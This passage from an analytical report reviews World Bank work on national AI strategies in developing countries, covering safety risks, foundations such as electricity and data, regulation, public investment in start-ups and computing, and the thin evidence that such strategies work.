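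Data protection was the main safeguard at the time of the World Bank's review, but governments now also discuss disinformation, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Some of these problems have already reached countries in the sample. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election.

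Iluobe and Selvan are more worried about what they call structural risks, such as a few companies or states gaining too much power through AI, or advanced systems pursuing goals that harm people. They find that African governments hardly discuss these risks. This seems slightly overstated, because by their own account Kenya's government discusses the concentration of power in its strategy. It treats the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data by foreign companies, as problems to solve.

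The ratings warrant some caution because the researchers based them on their own reading of each document and don't give a precise threshold between "medium" and "medium-high". They also note that governments can promise more in their strategies than they are able to carry out.

The researchers also partly disagree with the World Bank team about causes. They accept that governments short of money will put health, schools and electricity first, but argue that this can't fully explain the neglect of safety, because many of the harms are already happening. They also argue that technology companies help decide which issues governments take seriously. Their ratings give only mixed support to the idea that lack of money isn't the sole cause. Rwanda and Ethiopia were the only low-income countries on the 2020–21 list among the thirteen whose strategies they rated. Both strategies scored "medium-high"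 on safety, well above that of richer Egypt. But Ethiopia's public statements scored "low", as did those of Uganda, another low-income country.

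## What the review says on foundations, ethics and public investment

After its country cases, the World Bank team lists seven "flagship initiatives" that it describes as common among the eleven governments:

1. Support AI clusters and hubs in which government, universities and companies work together.
2. Invest continuously in research capability, including computing, data and algorithms, starting with practical applications and moving towards fundamental research.
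3. Invest directly in start-ups to make up for gaps in venture capital.
4. Develop talent through digital skills, science education and AI degrees, and by attracting and keeping people from abroad.
5. Set up a framework for governing data and algorithms that opens access to good data but keeps its processing fair, accountable, explainable, private and secure.
6. Target key sectors for economic growth and human development.
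7. Use AI to improve public services and save resources, while building expertise.

The team doesn't offer the list as advice. It says it is not concluding with best practices, because judging whether the policies worked would take more time and evidence.

The team thus concedes the main objection to the list, that a common practice may not be effective. Governments borrow from each other's plans, so a policy may be popular only because it is fashionable. The team also doesn't report how many of the eleven governments ran each initiative. An official therefore can't use the list to decide what to fund.

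### The firmer guidance of January 2020

The Bank had been more confident sixteen months earlier. In its January 2020 note, the World Bank set out six ways for governments to lead:

- write a national strategy with clear goals for catching up or leapfrogging;
- build AI capabilities, including a sound digital economy;
- build capacity within government;
- bring interested groups together, particularly companies;
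- create demand and market conditions for AI;
- ensure that AI is ethical, safe and responsible.

It also recommended that governments act as a "North Star" by setting the course for AI themselves.

The two documents overlap in content, but the note sets out what governments can do, while the review describes what some of them had done. Both describe AI policy as still in its infancy. In 2020 the Bank nonetheless expected to find best practices, but in 2021 the team said it was too early to name any. The later position is sounder because the team had no new evidence on results.

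### What the Bank recommends now

The Bank has since gone back to giving advice. The 2025 handbook by Bjurman Bergman and Appaya takes officials through seven modules: get set up; map the landscape; set the direction; define the focus; shape actions; prepare for implementation; and adopt, launch and adjust. Officials can use each module on its own. The modules include model terms of reference for a task force, a method for finding gaps in existing policy, and a template for tracking results.

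Bjurman Bergman and Appaya think that every government needs some kind of strategic approach to AI, but not necessarily a national AI strategy. A small country, for example, might just add a few AI priorities to its digital plan. This is a softer position than in 2020, when a strategy came first on the list. The handbook still has some of the review's weakness, because it draws many of its "emerging good practices" from an analysis of more than 30 existing strategies.

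A clearer order of priorities appears in the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's *World Development Report*. It recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages, laws and needs. Only later, and only in a few countries, should they advance the technology by building their own frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the time. The Bank expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits. Its policy matrix sorts measures by these three stages:

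| Area | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Cheap electrification, broadband, affordable devices | Modern grids, faster networks | Large-scale clean power for AI |
| Data | Digitised public records | Open datasets, data in local languages | Datasets for frontier research |
| Computing | Not applicable | Cloud vouchers, bulk buying, shared regional facilities | Domestic data centres for frontier work |
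| Business environment | Simpler registration and licensing, foreign investment | Same as adopt | Same as adopt |
| Innovation | Not applicable | Research grants, incubators, links between universities and firms | Research consortia, international partnerships |
| Basic skills | Early education, teacher training, AI literacy | Regular updates to curricula | Same as adapt |
| Advanced skills | Not applicable | Reform of universities and vocational training | Frontier research programmes |

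The Bank thinks that most low- and lower-middle-income countries should put most of their effort into the first column in the short to medium term. Several of the 2021 flagship initiatives, including hubs, research capability and support for start-ups, belong in the second and third columns. A poor country that used the 2021 list as a plan would therefore start some of the work in those columns too early.

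### Foundations

The World Bank's 2021 review says that broadband, digital platforms and cloud computing have helped AI to grow, but none of its eight policy domains covers electricity or internet access. It says more about skills and data, including locally sourced labelled datasets and marketplaces or trusts for sharing data.

The review gives better evidence of the size of the problem than of how to solve it. It cites the shortages of digital skills in developing countries and of women in AI, and gives examples of government schemes. But it doesn't show that any of the schemes led to more skilled workers or more use of data.

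The Bank now puts foundations first. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya group them as "4Cs": connectivity (including energy and devices), compute (processing power), context (data that reflect local conditions) and competency (skills). The World Bank's 2026 figures show why these come first. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. Among the region's ten-year-olds, 89% couldn't read and understand a simple text.

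For places like these, the Bank recommends "small AI", which does a narrow task or works where power, connectivity and devices are scarce. One example is Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana use by text message on basic phones. Pupils who had two half-hour sessions a week for eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. But in Kenya, an AI assistant that advised small businesses on WhatsApp helped only those already doing well, because they were better at choosing and applying the advice.

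Local data matter because AI tools often work badly outside the places where their training data came from. A tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Language is also a common obstacle, because most African languages have less than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio. In Malawi, a partnership involving the Bank signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. It increased the available high-quality audio in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of under $10 an hour. The Malawi example is much more specific than the 2021 review's advice to improve data access, but its results so far cover the supply of data and not its benefits.

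The Bank's advice on skills has also shifted its focus from specialists towards ordinary users. When the Bank surveyed firms in six developing countries, those not using AI most often gave a lack of knowledge or the cost as the reason. Having more people with AI doctorates would do little to help these firms. The Bank suggests online directories and advisers who match firms with suitable tools.

### Ethics and regulation

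The 2021 team was most concerned about surveillance, inequality, biased data and market concentration. Governments and companies can use facial recognition and data from connected devices to track people. AI may automate routine jobs and widen the gaps within and between countries, although the team noted that experts disagree about its effect on employment. Models built mostly in rich countries, with little data from poor ones, may be inaccurate or unsafe for people missing from the data. Large technology companies have the most data, talent and computing power, so competitors may never catch up. The team also warned that fake audio, video and personalised disinformation can deceive citizens.

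The team took these risks from published research rather than from its eleven cases. To address them, it proposes binding law to protect rights and safety, soft law, and rules for governing data. It favours soft law partly because governments can write and change it faster than legislation. But its clearest example is the ethics guidelines that companies wrote in Finland, and it gives no evidence that these guidelines changed what companies did.

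The remedies in the review address privacy and bias better than market concentration. The World Bank team mentions competition policy only as a way to support innovation. It also reports that some governments back national champions, but does not consider whether this would concentrate markets further.

In 2026 the Bank still recommends starting with voluntary standards, and counts more than 800 on AI, published or in development. Standards are more useful than broad principles because they explain how to do something, such as assess an AI system's impact or test its transparency. But the Bank warns that companies may formally adopt standards without following them, so it wants governments to write the most important ones into law where rights or public safety are at stake.

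The Bank is also sceptical of copying another country's AI law. It finds no single best approach to regulation and too little evidence to recommend a law covering every sector. Six economies outside the EU had passed such laws by mid-2026, five of them only in 2025. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into products. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya recommend the World Bank's *Global Trends in AI Governance* (2025) to officials who want more detail on the options.

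In the meantime, the Bank advises governments to use the laws they already have. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises for digital identification, and Senegal's regulator refused a company permission to monitor employees with facial recognition. Neither regulator needed an AI law to act, so data protection law can constrain AI more than the 2021 team's short discussion suggests, provided that regulators enforce it.

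Enforcement of data protection rules is often weak. The Bank found that 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Rich countries struggle with enforcement too. Italy's regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, but nobody has enforced the fine.

Voluntary standards appeal to governments with weak regulators, but these governments have the least influence over those standards. The Bank acknowledges that industry dominates the process and that officials from developing countries struggle to take part. A country that relies on standards may import rules that foreign companies helped write for themselves. International standards bodies promised in December 2025 to pay more attention to human rights and involve more groups, but it is too early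 to know whether this will help.

### Public investment

The World Bank's 2021 review describes three main uses of public money: research centres, computing power and direct funding for start-ups. It justifies funding start-ups on the grounds that a shortage of venture capital leaves promising firms without investors.

The evidence on public investment consists mostly of announcements and funding amounts. It doesn't show how many of the funded start-ups survived, what the research centres produced, or whether private investors would have paid for the same projects. Without that information, a large budget may just be a sign of a rich or ambitious government.

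The Bank still sees a shortage of finance for start-ups, but now puts more emphasis on sharing the risk with private investors. It suggests co-investment and partial loan guarantees. For example, South Korea's AX-Sprint programme requires private investors to put in at least 30%. Some evidence suggests that public support can help. Firms in Start-Up Chile, which offers money, office space and training, were more likely to raise capital and recruit staff. Firms in the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme had 20% higher job growth than others, though the programme may have picked firms that were already stronger. The Bank also warns that badly designed subsidies can leave taxpayers with the losses and well-connected firms with the profits.

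The Bank has moved furthest from the 2021 review on computing. The review described support for hardware as a feature of more advanced countries, and included China's supercomputers and chip deals among its examples without asking whether other countries could afford them. The Bank now advises most developing countries against trying to build frontier models or a fully independent AI industry. It projects that five American companies will make about $775 billion in capital investments in 2026, more than Argentina's annual economic output.

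A country that builds its own data centre will usually still depend on foreign chips. The centre may also raise electricity prices, use scarce water, or stand idle if the country has too few engineers and start-ups to use it. The Bank prefers cheaper ways to obtain computing power, such as vouchers for cloud services, bulk purchases and facilities that several countries share. It also recommends open models, which developers can download and modify. The UN Innovation Network's *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets*, which summarises a World Bank Group handbook for governments and investors, likewise suggests small AI as a starting point for many countries.

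The World Bank wants national systems to be interoperable, or able to work with several platforms and providers, so that countries don't depend on one supplier. Governments can require this when they buy AI. But buying from several countries has drawbacks, because the products may not work well together and may come with conflicting regulations.

The Bank makes a strong case on cost for adapting existing models rather than building new ones. The weakness is that this relies on others continuing to release good open models, and the share of notable new models released openly has fallen since 2020, according to the Bank's own data. Some countries may therefore want to keep the ability to build their own. The Bank accepts this for the few with enough resources, and cites India's Sarvam AI and the UAE's Falcon as models built from scratch to work better in local languages.

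### Do national strategies work?

The 2021 review team centred its research agenda on whether national AI strategies achieved their goals, how they affected the economy and individual sectors, and how AI could help lower-income countries. The team also called for research on how to combine laws with standards and industry guidelines, anticipate unemployment and inequality, and decide who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

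A brief web search found one study that measures the effects of national AI policies. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues used about 1.6 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 to follow inventors in 42 countries. They compared changes in inventors' work after their country's first national AI policy with changes over the same period in countries that did not yet have one. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps separate a policy's effect from worldwide trends.

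After a policy began, inventors filed more novel patents, meaning ones whose text had little in common with other AI patents of the time. These patents were riskier, with a higher chance of becoming breakthroughs but also of receiving no citations. Inventors' total output and average citations fell relative to the comparison group, then recovered after about three years. Output still grew in countries with a policy, but more slowly. In many European countries, both novelty and output declined. The researchers think this could be due to those countries' emphasis on regulation and guidance.

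The results suggest that national policies can change what inventors work on, but they are a weak test of today's strategies. The data end in 2019, so a country that first acted in 2017, as Finland and the UAE did, has at most two later years of data. The recovery must therefore come from countries that started earlier. The researchers also count broader programmes as AI policies, including an American robotics initiative from 2011. They report 120 policies in one place and 188 in another. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in countries that mostly adopt or adapt AI, as the Bank now recommends.

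The search found no study that measures whether national strategies increase investment, adoption by businesses or the quality of public services. Such studies may exist, but they would be hard to do well. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that few EU countries have had outsiders evaluate their strategies, and fewer than half have a dedicated budget for them. Money for AI is often part of wider digital spending, so researchers can't easily tell how much a strategy cost. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes a method for producing comparable figures.

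Brookings' *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* maps AI funding from 2014 to 2025 and finds that countries specialise. Estonia is strong in digital government and health, while Brazil is active in farming technology and logistics. This specialisation is a good reason not to copy another country's priorities, but the funding data don't show whether a strategy attracted any of the money.

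Governments are adopting AI strategies without waiting for better evidence of AI's benefits. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, emerging economies accounted for more than half of the new strategies in 2024. The Bank launched its 2026 report with a warning that the chance to gain from AI may not last, according to Fitzgerald's *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (2026). Yet the Bank admits in that report that it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth, creates more and better jobs or improves services at scale. In healthcare, only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

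The lack of evidence matters less for some policies than for others. Reliable electricity and better teaching would be worth having even if AI brought fewer benefits than expected, but a publicly funded AI data centre might not be.
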